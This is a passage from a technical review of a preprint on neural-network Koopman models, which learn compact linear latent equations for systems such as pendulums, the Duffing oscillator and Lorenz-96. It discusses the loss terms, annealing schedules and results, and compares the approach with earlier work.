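Moore and colleagues present the result as an estimated lower bound on the window, based on a pattern they saw in two systems and not derived from theory. Topel and Ferguson's predator-prey test provides some independent support because it also required about half a cycle, but it tested the recovery of a missing variable, not forecasting.

Some of the Duke group's other models used windows that look too short by this rule. One test system has three nested limit cycles and completes a cycle every 6.28 seconds. By the half-swing argument, its information should repeat every 3.14 seconds, but its window was only 0.95 seconds. The group used the same window for the Van der Pol oscillator, an electrical circuit whose cycle takes at least 6.28 seconds, and that model's predictions still closely matched the test data. The rule may be a reasonable starting point, but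 it does not seem to be a strict minimum for every system.

The rule also sets no upper limit. Kugiumtzis found that, with enough clean data, windows longer than the minimum always worked well. With noisy data there was a maximum useful length, which shrank towards the minimum as the noise increased. Kugiumtzis was estimating the dimension of attractors, so the limit may be different for a network trained to forecast.

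Moore and colleagues write that few studies, if any, had compared information measures with model performance, but there is at least one clear precedent. In *A new method for choosing parameters in delay reconstruction-based forecast strategies*, Garland, James and Bradley (2015) measured how much information a whole window shares with the value to be predicted, and compared it with the errors of a simple method that forecasts by finding similar windows in the past. The errors were generally smaller when the window shared more information with that value.

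Garland and colleagues also show that the best window depends on the task. For a 22-variable version of the Lorenz-96 atmospheric model, standard rules suggested eight values spaced 26 time steps apart. This window scored 3.46 on their measure, while a window of two consecutive values scored 5.30. They were predicting only one step ahead, whereas the Duke group trained most of its models to forecast many seconds ahead. An advantage of Garland and colleagues' measure is that it treats the window as a whole, while the Duke curves compare only two measurements at a time.

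### The size of the input

The Duke group's version of the Lorenz-96 model has 40 variables. In its periodic form, the recordings have a time step of 0.05 seconds and the window is 0.95 seconds long. If the encoder uses every sample, it receives the present one and 19 earlier ones:

20 samples × 40 variables = 800 numbers

The encoder compresses these input numbers into 14 latent variables. For the chaotic form, with a window of 0.80 seconds and a time step of 0.02 seconds, the same estimate gives 1,640 input numbers, compared with 44 for the pendulum.

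Such a model therefore needs a short history of the system as well as its present state. A continuous recording provides that history for forecasting. The requirement matters more for mapping an eigenfunction over all possible states, because every point on the map needs its own past. Researchers can calculate that past for a simulated system by running the known equations backwards, but it has to come from the recordings when the equations are unknown.

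## The network, its loss function and its training schedule

Moore and colleagues train the encoder, the decoder and the matrix G together by minimising the loss, a weighted sum of five errors. The choice of errors matters because some can be tiny even when the model has learned nothing about the motion.

### One training example

Take the simulated pendulum and pick a moment t₀ in one of its recordings. The window X₀ holds 22 measurements of the angle and speed up to that moment, or 44 numbers. From these the encoder, E, computes three latent variables:

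z₀ = E(X₀)

The linear equations then give the latent variables at every later sampling time t_j:

ẑ_j = e^(G(t_j − t₀)) z₀

The hat marks a prediction. The pendulum model trains on predictions up to 20 seconds ahead, so j runs from 1 to 400. The decoder, D, converts each prediction into an angle and a speed:

x̂_j = D(ẑ_j)

The recording contains the true angle and speed at those 400 times, so the program can measure the errors directly. It also runs the encoder on the 400 later windows and compares the results with the predicted latent variables. Each update to the network weights and G uses a batch of 2,400 examples for the pendulum, and the main part of training goes through the data 130 times.

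The matrix exponential is easiest to picture for two latent variables with the pendulum's small-swing eigenvalues, −0.1 ± 3.13i. In suitable coordinates, multiplying by e^(Gt) shrinks the pair by a factor of e^(−0.1t) and rotates it through 3.13t radians. Over 0.05 seconds, the pair shrinks by half a percent and rotates 9 degrees. Over 20 seconds, it shrinks to 13.5 percent of its original size and rotates almost ten full circles. Once the computer has calculated e^(Gt), advancing the pair over either interval takes only one multiplication.

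### Why this costs less than stepping a nonlinear model

The lab's previous method used a neural network F as its equation of motion, dV/dt = F(V). Such a model has to compute its steps in order, because each starts from the result of the last. Reaching 20 seconds in steps of 0.05 seconds takes 400 steps, and the common fourth-order Runge–Kutta method evaluates F four times per step, for a total of 1,600 sequential evaluations.

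With a linear model, the computer calculates the 400 matrices e^(0.05G), e^(0.10G) and so on, and applies them to the whole batch at once. For the pendulum, these matrices contain only 3,600 numbers in total. The encoder and decoder must still process all 400 time points during training, but they can process them in parallel. After training, a user who only wants the state 20 seconds ahead runs the encoder and decoder once each.

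Training also requires calculating how a small change in the model or the starting state changes a prediction. *Invertible continuous latent dynamic for long-term data assimilation in complex physical systems* (Grozavescu, Meunier and colleagues, 2026) compares this calculation for stepped and linear latent models. In a stepped model, the effect of the starting state on step 400 is a product of 400 matrices, one for each step. Such long products often explode or vanish. In a linear latent model, the product has only three factors, one each for the encoder, e^(Gt) and the decoder. The middle factor can still explode or vanish, but whether it does depends only on G. In a small test with a one-variable system, the linear model was about as accurate as two stepped networks. The computation required grew with the number of steps for the stepped networks and stayed constant for the linear model.

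How much time the linear model saves depends on which model it is compared with. Grozavescu and colleagues report that their linear model forecasts fluid flows more than 110 times faster than a diffusion model, a type of network that builds each forecast by repeatedly removing noise. The linear model took 1.15 milliseconds per step, and the diffusion model took 126.57. An ordinary convolutional network took 3.46 milliseconds, but a transformer-based network was faster than the linear model, at 0.60 milliseconds.

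Because G contains rates of change, the model can make predictions at time steps other than that of its training data. *Towards Efficient and Stable Ocean State Forecasting* (2026) describes a similar model that learned from data sampled five hours apart and gave similar-looking forecasts at intervals of one and ten hours. Moore and colleagues use this flexibility to train over especially long horizons, spacing the predictions further apart rather than adding more of them.

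### Reconstruction and rates of change

The first error is the reconstruction error, which compares the decoder's output with the present measurement:

L_rec = (1/n)·‖D(E(X₀)) − x₀‖²

The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences. Dividing by n, the number of measured quantities, gives their average. Without this reconstruction term, training could lose information about the present state that the decoder needs. Moore and colleagues consider reconstruction fundamental, because a decoder that cannot reproduce the present measurement will not reproduce future ones accurately either.

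The second error concerns rates of change. There are two ways to calculate how fast the latent variables are changing at t₀. The linear equations give G·E(X₀). The chain rule gives another answer, from how strongly each input affects each latent variable and how fast that input is changing. The two should agree:

L_rate = (1/m)·‖G·E(X₀) − (∂E/∂X)·X₀'‖²

Here m is the number of latent variables, ∂E/∂X is the table of the encoder's sensitivities to its inputs, and X₀' contains the inputs' rates of change. Neural network software can compute the sensitivities exactly.

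This term comes from *Physics-Informed Koopman Network* (Liu, Sholokhov and colleagues, 2022). They assumed the governing equations were known, so they could calculate the rates of change for any state. In the earlier parabola example, their network found the correct eigenvalues from randomly chosen states, without any simulated trajectories.

When the equations are unknown, the rates have to be estimated from the recordings, which makes them sensitive to noise. If each measured angle has an error of about 0.01 radians and the samples are 0.05 seconds apart, subtracting neighbouring angles and dividing by the time step gives a speed with a typical error of 0.28 radians per second. The Duke pendulum recordings include the speed, but the rate at which the speed changes still has to be estimated.

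The chain-rule term rules out one kind of wrong answer that sampled predictions allow. A latent variable that makes an extra full turn between samples has the same values at every sampling time as one that doesn't. For example, with samples 0.05 seconds apart, latent variables with frequencies of 3.13 and 128.8 radians per second can have identical sampled values. The chain-rule term distinguishes these variables because their rates of change are very different. An error this large may be unlikely in practice, and Moore and colleagues report no experiment that removes only this term.

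### Latent prediction and the encoder that returns zero

The third error compares the predicted latent variables with those the encoder computes from later windows:

L_latent = (1/mT)·Σ γ^(j−1)·‖e^(G(t_j − t₀))·E(X₀) − E(X_j)‖²

The sum runs over the T future steps. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 gives distant predictions less weight.

A condition on rates alone would let small errors accumulate. If a model makes the latent variables 0.1 percent too large at each step, they are 49 percent too large after 400 steps. Grozavescu and colleagues trained models of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test problem, to predict between one and ten steps ahead, then ran each model for 100 steps. The mean squared error was 89.9 after one-step training, 0.30 after two-step training and 0.10 after ten-step training.

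Latent prediction has a trivial solution, though. Suppose that the encoder returns zero for every window. The predicted latent variables are then

e^(G(t_j − t₀))·0 = 0

and the encoder also returns zero for the later window, so the error is exactly zero for any matrix G. The chain-rule error is zero too, because the latent variables never change. The model satisfies both conditions perfectly and contains no information about the pendulum.

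*SJEPA* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If an encoder can map every input to the same point, and the equation of motion can keep that point fixed, the latent-prediction error can reach zero without the encoder learning anything useful. *SJEPA* adds that a preference for simple equations further favors this solution, because staying still is the simplest motion to describe. This is a particular concern for the Duke method, which aims for as few equations as possible.

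The reconstruction term rules out an encoder that sets every latent variable to zero. With such an encoder, the decoder can return only one fixed angle and speed, which describes a swinging pendulum's motion poorly. *Understanding Latent-Dimension Scaling in Dynamical-System Learning through Spectral Reliability* (Sakata, Miyauchi and Kawahara, 2026) includes a reconstruction term for this reason.

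The reconstruction error doesn't stop the latent variables from becoming very small. If the encoder makes them 100 times smaller and the decoder first multiplies them by 100, the reconstruction is unchanged. The latent-prediction and chain-rule errors become 10,000 times smaller because they are squared, but the forecasts are no better.

One remedy is to measure errors relative to the size of the latent variables. Sakata and colleagues measure how far each candidate eigenfunction departs from its supposed growth or rotation, then divide by the eigenfunction's own size, so shrinking the eigenfunction doesn't reduce the error. This relative error gave better median forecasts than ordinary latent prediction on all six chaotic systems they tested, with every number of latent variables they tried. It still has to be combined with a reconstruction loss, because a constant observable has zero relative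 error.

### Predicting the measurements

Moore and colleagues chose a different remedy. They kept the ordinary latent error and added a fourth term, which decodes each forecast and compares it with the recording:

L_state = (1/nT)·Σ γ^(j−1)·‖D(e^(G(t_j − t₀))·E(X₀)) − x_j‖²

This error is in the units of the measurements, so rescaling the latent variables cannot reduce it. Rescaling can still shrink the first two latent errors, but with the new term, a model that forecasts poorly has a large error in at least one term of its loss.

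Another reason to check the decoded forecast is that the decoder is nonlinear, so the same latent error can have very different consequences. In the earlier limit-cycle example, the latent variable w determined the distance from the origin as r = 1/√(1 + w). An error of 1 in w hardly matters when the true value is 99, since predicting 98 gives a distance of 0.1005 rather than 0.1000. When the true value is 0, predicting 1 gives a distance of 0.71 rather than 1.

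Even errors in measured units can need rescaling. In the Hodgkin–Huxley nerve model, the voltage varies by tens of millivolts, while the other three variables are probabilities between 0 and 1. With plain squared errors, a one-millivolt error would count as much as mistaking a probability of 0 for 1. So for this system, Moore and colleagues divided each variable's error by that variable's typical spread.

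The Duke group added a state-prediction term to the loss of the Physics-Informed Koopman Network, which lacked one. The 2017 loss of Lusch and colleagues already contained such a term, along with another for the single largest error in the data.

### A penalty on growing modes

The fifth term depends only on the eigenvalues μ_j of G:

L_growth = Σ max(0, Re μ_j)

Only eigenvalues μ_j with a positive real part, which correspond to growing modes, add to this loss term, and each contributes Re μ_j in full.

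A growing mode can be almost invisible during training. Suppose a mode has an eigenvalue of 0.05 and starts at 0.001, in units where the main motion has size 1. By the end of the 20-second training horizon, it has reached only 0.0027, but after 200 seconds it has reached 22 and dominates the forecast. The pendulum loses energy through friction, so its real motion has no such growth.

The total loss is

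L = L_rec + α₁L_rate + α₂L_latent + α₃L_state + α₄L_growth

where the weights α₁ to α₄ set the importance of the last four terms. The growth penalty is therefore a soft one. Training can leave an eigenvalue slightly positive if this reduces the other errors enough.

Miller, O'Neill and colleagues had earlier used a different eigenvalue penalty in *Eigenvalue Initialisation and Regularisation for Koopman Autoencoders* (2022). Their models advance in fixed steps, so a mode keeps its size when its eigenvalue has size 1. Their penalty pulls every eigenvalue towards size 1, which discourages decay as well as growth. On four datasets, the penalty alone reduced the accumulated forecasting error by 1 to 34 percent. The Duke penalty does not discourage decay, so it suits systems with friction better. Miller and colleagues also mention a stricter option, by Shaowu Pan and Karthik Duraisamy, that restricts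 the matrix to a form whose eigenvalues cannot produce growth.

### The comparison with Physics-Informed Koopman Networks

Moore and colleagues tested their additions on a simulated magnetic mass-spring-damper. This is a magnet on a spring, with friction, that moves past a second, fixed magnet that repels it. They used 700 trajectories for training and 300 for testing, each 40 seconds long and free of noise. All models had five latent variables and trained on forecasts of 16 seconds, or 400 steps. The group ran 25 trials of each of four variants:

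| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| Physics-Informed Koopman Network: reconstruction, chain rule and latent prediction | Poor state forecasts, unreliable eigenvalues and a collapsing latent space |
| The same with delayed inputs | Marginally better |
| State prediction added | State forecasts ten times as accurate as the original network's, but a median of one growing mode per model |
| Growth penalty added | Best overall |

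The first variant included a reconstruction loss, and its latent space still collapsed. This fits the rescaling argument, because that loss rules out an encoder that always returns zero but allows one whose output keeps shrinking.

The tenfold gain is the least surprising result, because the group added state-prediction error to the loss and then measured a fall in that same error. The original network was also designed for a different situation, in which the equations are known and recordings are scarce, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well it does its intended job. A comparison with the loss of Lusch and colleagues would have been more informative, because that loss already contained state prediction. All four variants include reconstruction, the chain rule and latent prediction, so three of the five loss terms remain untested.

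Grozavescu and colleagues provide some evidence on latent errors. When they removed all the latent terms from their loss, the error on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation was 2.40, compared with 0.10 for their full ten-step model. But their latent terms, unlike the Duke group's, also include a backward prediction, which must recover the earlier latent variables from the later ones, and a check on the direction of the predicted change.

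Friction removes energy from the magnet and spring, so none of the model's modes should grow, yet half or more of the models without the penalty had at least one growing mode. The magnet can come to rest in two places, and a model can distinguish them with a static mode, whose eigenvalue should be zero. A small fitting error could make that eigenvalue slightly positive, which may explain some of the growing modes.

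Other groups have obtained stable eigenvalues without strictly enforcing stability. Grozavescu and colleagues found that most of the eigenvalues in their fluid models had negative real parts, which they attribute to training on forecasts of several steps. This is plausible because a fast-growing mode soon ruins such a forecast. But they also started training from a damped matrix, encouraged decay with what they call spectral regularisation, and penalised abrupt changes in the size of the latent variables, so it is hard to tell how much the multi-step forecasts contributed. In the Duke experiment, growing modes remained without its own penalty, even with a training horizon of 400 steps.

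None of the eigenvalues in the ocean model mentioned above had a positive real part. *Towards Efficient and Stable Ocean State Forecasting* treats this as evidence of stability but not as a formal guarantee for the decoded forecasts. The same caution applies to the Duke models, because the penalty acts on G, while forecast accuracy also depends on the encoder and decoder.

### Raising the weights gradually

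A loss with five terms is hard to minimise. Moore and colleagues expect it to have many local minima, where every small adjustment increases the loss although much better solutions exist elsewhere. The outcome also depends heavily on the weights α₁ to α₄. Researchers often choose such weights by hand or try random values, but the Duke group changes them during training according to a schedule, which is called annealing.

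They took the schedule from Fu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, who developed it for another kind of autoencoder. It divides training into M equal cycles. If k measures progress through the current cycle, from 0 to 1, then each weight is

α = g(k) while k ≤ R, and α = 1 afterwards

The function g rises from 0 to 1 over a share R of each cycle. (Moore and colleagues' text describes R as the share spent at full weight, but their formula makes it the share spent rising, as in the original schedule.) With one cycle and R = 0.5, a weight rises during the first half of training and stays at 1 during the second. With four cycles, it returns to 0 and rises again three times. The group calls the one-cycle schedule monotonic and the schedule with several cycles cyclical.

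The reconstruction term has a weight of 1 throughout training. The group first trains the encoder and decoder on reconstruction alone, before adding the other terms. This first stage takes five passes through the data for most systems and 20 for the experimental magnetic pendulum, compared with 100 to 200 for the main training.

Keeping this first stage short may be important. Grozavescu and colleagues tried a longer version, training the encoder and decoder alone for 50 passes, then freezing them and training only the matrix for 100. This worked badly because the latent variables from the first stage were difficult to describe with linear equations, so they went back to training everything together. The Duke schedule never freezes the encoder, so the encoder can still adapt as the linear conditions gain weight.

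### Looking further ahead as training proceeds

The group also raises the discount factor γ, so that the model learns to predict the near future first and the more distant future later. They describe this as a form of curriculum learning, in which a model learns easier tasks before harder ones.

Distant predictions are risky early in training because G can still be far from correct. The size of a mode after time t is proportional to e^(μt), and its sensitivity to μ is t·e^(μt). At 20 seconds, the sensitivity is 20 if μ is zero. If μ is 0.5, it is about 440,000, so a single distant prediction can produce a very large adjustment. If μ is −0.5, the sensitivity is about 0.001, and the prediction has almost no effect on μ. Starting with short forecasts avoids both extremes while the eigenvalues stabilize.

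The difficulty is that γ affects distant predictions very unevenly. The prediction at step j has a weight of γ^(j−1), which gives these values:

| γ | Weight at step 25 | Weight at step 100 | Weight at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.080 | 0.00003 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.018 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose γ rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line. The weight at step 400 stays below 1 percent until γ reaches 0.9885, then climbs to 100 percent during the last 1.2 percent of the rise. If the rise takes 5,000 adjustments, this climb takes fewer than 60 of them, so the distant predictions gain almost all their weight abruptly. In one of the group's training runs with a straight-line schedule, the errors jumped at about the 5,000th adjustment, just as γ reached 1. Moore and colleagues attribute the jump to exploding gradients, meaning adjustments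 that suddenly become far too large.

They therefore switched to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens as it approaches 1, which gives training more time in the narrow range where distant predictions gain weight. For example, a logistic curve with a steepness of 12, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, spends about a seventh of its rise time above 0.9885, roughly 12 times as long as a straight line would.

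### The Duffing experiment

To measure the effect of annealing, the group trained models of the Duffing oscillator, the particle in a landscape with two valleys. They used 350 trajectories for training and 150 for testing, with five latent variables. Training covered forecasts of 400 steps, or 20 seconds, and testing covered 600 steps. They compared three strategies, with 25 trials of each:

- In the baseline, the weights α₁ to α₄ and γ stayed fixed during training. The program drew each weight at random between 0.01 and 1, and γ between 0.9 and 1.
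- In monotonic annealing, the weights and γ rose once along a sigmoid. The program varied the length of the rise, between 20 and 80 percent of training for the weights and between 50 and 90 percent for γ.
- In cyclical annealing, they rose repeatedly, with two to eight cycles for the weights and two to five for γ.

Both kinds of annealing reduced the prediction errors in both the latent variables and the measured state by a factor of nearly 100. Reconstruction and the chain-rule error stayed about the same. The monotonic schedule did slightly better than the cyclical one, so the group used it for its main models.

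The improvement is this large partly because of how the baseline was trained. When γ is random between 0.9 and 1, its typical value is 0.95, which gives the prediction at step 100 a weight of only 0.6 percent. The prediction at step 400 has a weight of at least 1 percent only if γ is above 0.9885, which should happen in about three trials out of 25. Most baseline models therefore learned almost nothing from the second half of the training horizon, but then had to predict 600 steps in the test. The annealed models finished training with γ at or near 1. They probably did better partly because they trained on distant predictions at all, whether or not raising γ gradually helped.

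A fairer baseline would keep γ at 1 from the start. The group made this comparison with the pendulum, though apparently with only one model of each kind. A model with a short horizon and γ = 1 predicted well until slightly past its training horizon, then deteriorated. One with a longer horizon and γ = 1 predicted well within that horizon but gave physically unrealistic forecasts beyond it. A third, with a long horizon and a cyclical schedule for γ, stayed accurate well past its training horizon. This is more direct evidence that the gradual change itself matters, but three models are too few to show how large the effect is.

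Grozavescu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from a related technique. They compared equal weights for all steps with a cosine schedule, which gives more weight to near-term predictions early in training. For turbulent airflow near the speed of sound, the schedule reduced the error over 240 steps by 12 percent, from 0.0170 to 0.0149. For a smoother flow, it made no difference.

The pendulum comparison also shows why accuracy within the training horizon is a poor guide for choosing a model. The second model looked good until its forecast passed that horizon. Moore and colleagues therefore recommend judging models over a longer horizon than the one used in training. For their main models they extended the horizon modestly, from 20 seconds to 22.5 for the pendulum and from 20 to 25 for the Duffing oscillator. For the chaotic version of the atmospheric model, the training and evaluation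 horizons were both 0.8 seconds.

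## How many equations each system needed, and how well they predicted

Moore and colleagues tested their method on nine systems. They simulated seven from known equations and built the other two, a magnetic pendulum and a double pendulum, in the laboratory. The Lorenz-96 model of the atmosphere appears twice in the table because they ran it in a periodic and a chaotic form.

| System | State variables | Latent variables | Recordings | Training horizon |
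|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 800 of 40 s | 20 s |
| Van der Pol circuit | 2 | 3 | 400 of 45 s | 20 s |
| Nested limit cycles | 2 | 3 | 600 of 50 s | 20 s |
| Hodgkin–Huxley nerve cell | 4 | 3 | 500 of 44 ms | 18 ms |
| Lorenz-96 atmosphere, periodic | 40 | 14 | 400 of 25 s | 11 s |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 6 | 600 of 50 s | 20 s |
| Magnetic mass-spring-damper | 2 | 6 | 800 of 40 s | 16 s |
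| Magnetic pendulum (laboratory) | 2 | 6 | 900 of 10 s | 6 s |
| Double pendulum (laboratory) | 4 | – | 795 of 26 s | 3 s |
| Lorenz-96 atmosphere, chaotic | 40 | – | 1,250 of 20 s | 0.8 s |

The preprint lists the nerve cell's times in seconds, but the constants in the cell's equations show that they are in milliseconds. The dashes mark the chaotic cases, for which the group does not state a chosen number of latent variables.

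The laboratory recordings total 2.5 hours for the magnetic pendulum and 5.7 hours for the double pendulum, which is a lot of data for two tabletop devices. Moore and colleagues say the method's data efficiency should be improved, especially where measurements are expensive.

### What the systems do

The Van der Pol oscillator began as a model of circuits with vacuum tubes. Its equation is

x'' = ν(1 − x²)x' − x

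where ν is positive. When x is between −1 and 1, the first term pushes in the direction of motion and adds energy. Outside that range it acts as friction. Small oscillations therefore grow, large ones shrink, and both approach one stable limit cycle.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes how a nerve cell fires. With the group's constants, the voltage V across the cell's membrane obeys

V' = 10 − 120m³h(V − 50) − 36n⁴(V + 77) − 0.3(V + 54.4)

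The 10 is a steady current fed into the cell. The next two terms are sodium and potassium currents through channels in the membrane, and the last is a small leak current. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels have opened, and each has its own equation that depends on the voltage. The steady current makes the cell fire repeatedly, which is another limit cycle.

Lorenz-96 divides a circle of latitude into 40 sections and gives each a single atmospheric quantity, x_i:

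x_i' = (x_{i+1} − x_{i−2})·x_{i−1} − x_i + F

The product passes energy between neighbouring sections without changing the total, −x_i drains energy, and the constant F supplies it. The system settles into a repeating motion when F = 2.75 and is chaotic when F = 8.

The nested system circles the origin at a steady rate while its distance r from the origin obeys

r' = r(1/3 − r)(2/3 − r)(1 − r)

The rate is zero on three circles, which are all limit cycles. Under this equation, only the circles at r = 1/3 and r = 1 are attractors, although a caption in the preprint describes all three that way. A trajectory that starts slightly off the circle at r = 2/3 drifts away from it.

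For the Duffing oscillator, the particle in a landscape with two valleys, the group added friction:

x'' = x − 0.5x' − x³

The preprint has a plus sign before the friction term. This must be a misprint, because the particle would then gain energy as it moved and never settle, whereas the group's particle comes to rest in one valley or the other.

The magnetic mass-spring-damper also has two stable resting positions, where the spring force and the magnetic repulsion balance. With the constants in the preprint, these are at about x = −0.61 and x = 2.55. The system's potential energy is asymmetric, so many more starting states lead to one position than to the other.

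A damped system spends most of a long recording close to rest, so carelessly chosen starting points would give many small, slow motions and few energetic ones. The group drew the starting states from a distribution that counters this bias. For the mass-spring-damper, they also balanced the data so that equal numbers of runs ended in each resting place, which makes the rarer outcome easier to learn.

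### Choosing the number of variables

To find out how many latent variables a system needs, Moore and colleagues trained models with different numbers of variables and compared their errors on validation runs. They looked for the point where the error levelled off and chose the smallest model that did not predict significantly worse than larger ones. They call this a brute-force search and give no numerical cut-off, so the choice involves some judgement. For the pendulum, the error still fell slightly between three variables and four, but they stayed with three because the error was already tiny.

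The two-variable pendulum model missed the rise in frequency as friction narrows the swings, the kind of error the rule is meant to avoid. By the theorem mentioned earlier, two eigenfunctions are in principle enough for a damped pendulum, so the model probably failed more because the two-variable description is hard to learn than because of the pendulum itself.

The four-variable model predicted well but contained an extra frequency and an extra eigenfunction that the forecasts did not need. Moore and colleagues think these additional modes are probably false. They could also be genuine but redundant, since multiplying two eigenfunctions produces a third. Following the extra eigenfunction along recorded trajectories would help show which is true, but the group reports no such check.

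For the Van der Pol oscillator, two variables reproduced the repeating motion but not the approach to it. Two linear variables that oscillate steadily repeat from the start, so anything the decoder computes from them does too. A third variable that decays can represent the approach, as in the earlier limit-cycle example. The four-variable model again predicted accurately, but its latent variables had no clear structure. Moore and colleagues read this as overfitting based on how the modes looked. The forecasts gave no sign of it. In the nested system, error also fell substantially between two variables and three.

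The nerve cell is the most surprising entry in the table, because its error levelled off at three variables, one fewer than in the original equations. Moore and colleagues say this suggests redundancy in Hodgkin and Huxley's choice of variables. The likely source is m, which adjusts to a change in voltage in about 0.3 milliseconds at −65 millivolts, while n takes 4.6 and h takes 7.7. Because m closely follows the voltage, a model loses little by not tracking it separately. Physiologists have long known that the model can be simplified. The FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, a standard simplification, have only two variables, although they are nonlinear.

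The method reduced the periodic atmosphere from 40 variables to 14. Once the motion repeats, a single number, the position within the cycle, determines all 40 values, and two linear variables are enough to represent that position. The other 12 probably describe how different starting patterns die away, though the group does not analyse them this way.

The group settled on six variables for the Duffing oscillator. A four-variable model predicted most of the motion but missed the small oscillations at the bottom of a valley. The error also levelled off at six variables for the mass-spring-damper and the laboratory pendulum.

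Moore and colleagues suggest that systems could be compared by how many variables they need, because systems that behave alike often need the same number. Three systems with two resting places needed six variables each, and four simpler ones needed three. But the periodic atmosphere has a limit cycle like the Van der Pol oscillator and needed 14, so the number also depends on how many ways there are to approach the attractor.

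The nested system is an exception, because it has two attractors but needed only three variables. A plausible explanation is that its motion never stops. A steady oscillation in a linear system keeps its size forever, so the latent oscillation can have one size for the inner cycle and another for the outer. In the Duffing oscillator every oscillation dies out, so the model needs a separate constant variable to mark which valley the motion is in. That constant and two variables for the dying oscillation make only three, but the Duffing model used six. The rule finds how many variables work well with this network and training schedule, and the smallest possible number may be lower.

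### How good the forecasts were

For the non-chaotic systems, the forecasts followed the true motion closely. Starting from the upright position, the pendulum model reproduced both the angle and the speed, including the change in frequency. The Van der Pol and nerve-cell models reproduced the approach to the limit cycle as well as the cycle itself. The atmosphere model used 14 latent variables to forecast all 40 values over a long period.

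The Duffing forecasts were harder. In one example, the particle starts with enough energy to cross the ridge several times before settling into a valley. Moore and colleagues also chose a nearby starting point from which the particle settles in the opposite valley, and the model predicted both outcomes correctly. The mass-spring-damper model reproduced the sudden, almost collision-like jumps in speed when the magnets come close.

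The result for the magnetic pendulum is probably the most valuable, because the recordings came from a real device with measurement noise, and nobody gave the program an equation. The model predicted example runs ending in each of the pendulum's resting places. But the test was shorter than for the simulated systems. The group trained on 6-second forecasts and chose the model by its performance over 6.6 seconds.

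Long forecasts are harder for some systems than for others. The Duffing particle is hardest to predict in the first few seconds, when it crosses the ridge. Once it is in a valley, most of the remaining forecast is nearly constant, because oscillations near the bottom lose half their size every 2.8 seconds. The Van der Pol oscillator never comes to rest, so small timing errors add up. A model whose frequency was 1 percent wrong would be up to 14 degrees out of step after 24 seconds, the validation horizon. Close agreement over that time therefore means that the model's frequency is nearly right.

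The group shows selected examples of which valley a run ends in, but does not report what share of test runs end in the right one. It also does not train a nonlinear model on the same recordings, so the results do not show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a linear model.

### Smaller than what?

Six of the systems need more latent variables than they have state variables. Only the nerve cell and the periodic atmosphere need fewer. "Compact" therefore means smaller than earlier linear models, and Moore and colleagues give sizes for such models of two systems:

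| System | Earlier linear models | Duke model |
|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 21, 100 and 1,000 variables | 6 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 20, 28 and 100 variables | 3 |

These are the sizes in the preprint's introduction. Its results section lists the Van der Pol models as 100, 28 and 28.

The group took all these numbers from publications and reran none of the models, which matters because the models had different purposes. Peitz, Otto and Rowley built the 21-variable model to steer a Duffing oscillator with an outside force, and described it in *Data-Driven Model Predictive Control using Interpolated Koopman Generators* (2020). A controller of this kind recomputes its plan continually, so it needs predictions only a short way ahead. Their variables were the 21 products of powers of position and speed up to the fifth degree, counting the constant. They fitted the model using only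 100 randomly chosen states, evaluating the known equation at each state under two settings of the force. The model predicted very accurately for about one second from most starting points.

Takeishi, Kawahara and Yairi (2017), in *Learning Koopman Invariant Subspaces for Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, used the 100-variable model, a neural network, to find the eigenvalues of the damped Duffing oscillator and the border between its basins of attraction. The user sets the number of variables in their method, and they used 4 for a simpler system, 16 for a limit cycle and 10 for recordings of a laser. They did not report searching for the smallest number that would work for the Duffing oscillator, so their use of 100 is not evidence that it needs that many.

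Williams and colleagues also mapped the basins, using a constant and 1,000 fixed functions centred on clusters of the data. They had 1,000 recordings of 2.5 seconds each, most of which ended before the particle came to rest. Their model combined these recordings and put 46 of 10,000 data points in the wrong basin. They wrote that they were not aiming for highly accurate eigenfunctions in this example, and they did not test long forecasts.

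The 20-variable model of the Van der Pol oscillator comes from *Optimal construction of Koopman eigenfunctions for prediction and control* (Korda and Mezić, 2018). Korda and Mezić choose a set of eigenvalues and assign each eigenfunction a value at the start of every recording. That value then grows or decays along the recording at the rate set by the eigenvalue. Finally, they fit a smooth function to the resulting values.

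Korda and Mezić recover the state as a weighted sum of the eigenfunctions. The Duke decoder is nonlinear, so it can recover the state from fewer variables, as in the parabola example. Part of the reduction in size therefore comes from the decoder computing what would otherwise require more linear equations. This does not explain the difference in size from the model by Takeishi and colleagues, who also used a neural network to recover the measurements.

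The number of functions is a poor measure of what a model can do. *Data-driven Koopman mode approximation* (2026) tried polynomials up to the sixth degree, 28 functions in all, on a Duffing oscillator. They failed to recover its basins, mainly because polynomials cannot represent the sudden jump at the border. A different algorithm in the same paper roughly recovered the basins from only two computed modes.

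The differences between the tasks do not all favour the Duke group, however. Williams and colleagues and Takeishi and colleagues started their recordings from positions and speeds between −2 and 2. Moore and colleagues point out that basin maps made from such recordings covered a small region and did not show the spiral pattern that arises when the particle swings repeatedly across the ridge. Their own six-variable model covers those swings and forecasts far beyond the one second that Peitz and colleagues reported, so at least in forecasting it did a harder task with fewer variables.

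A more relevant comparison would have been with *Linearly-Recurrent Autoencoder Networks for Learning Dynamics* (Otto and Rowley, 2017), which had already combined a neural encoder, a linear rule and a nonlinear decoder. Otto and Rowley gave up recovering the state as a weighted sum to obtain very small linear models. They trained on sequences of several steps, gave distant predictions less weight, and found that using few variables was enough to prevent overfitting. They also applied the method to the damped Duffing oscillator. Moore and colleagues cite later work by both researchers but not this paper, and they did not run its method on their data.

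The group did rerun the Physics-Informed Koopman Network on the mass-spring-damper and compared training with and without annealing on the Duffing oscillator. Both experiments, described in the previous section, used five latent variables, one fewer than the group later chose for these systems. They test the loss function and the training schedule at a fixed size, so they cannot show that the method needs fewer variables than its competitors for the same accuracy.

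### A Duffing model with three learned variables

*KoopCell* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a newer study, suggests that six is not the minimum for the Duffing oscillator. It fitted the oscillator with three learned variables and a constant term. The method is for biology. Sequencing a single cell's RNA destroys the cell, so biologists get snapshots of different cells at different times and cannot follow one cell as it develops. The program must infer the motion from how the whole population shifts.

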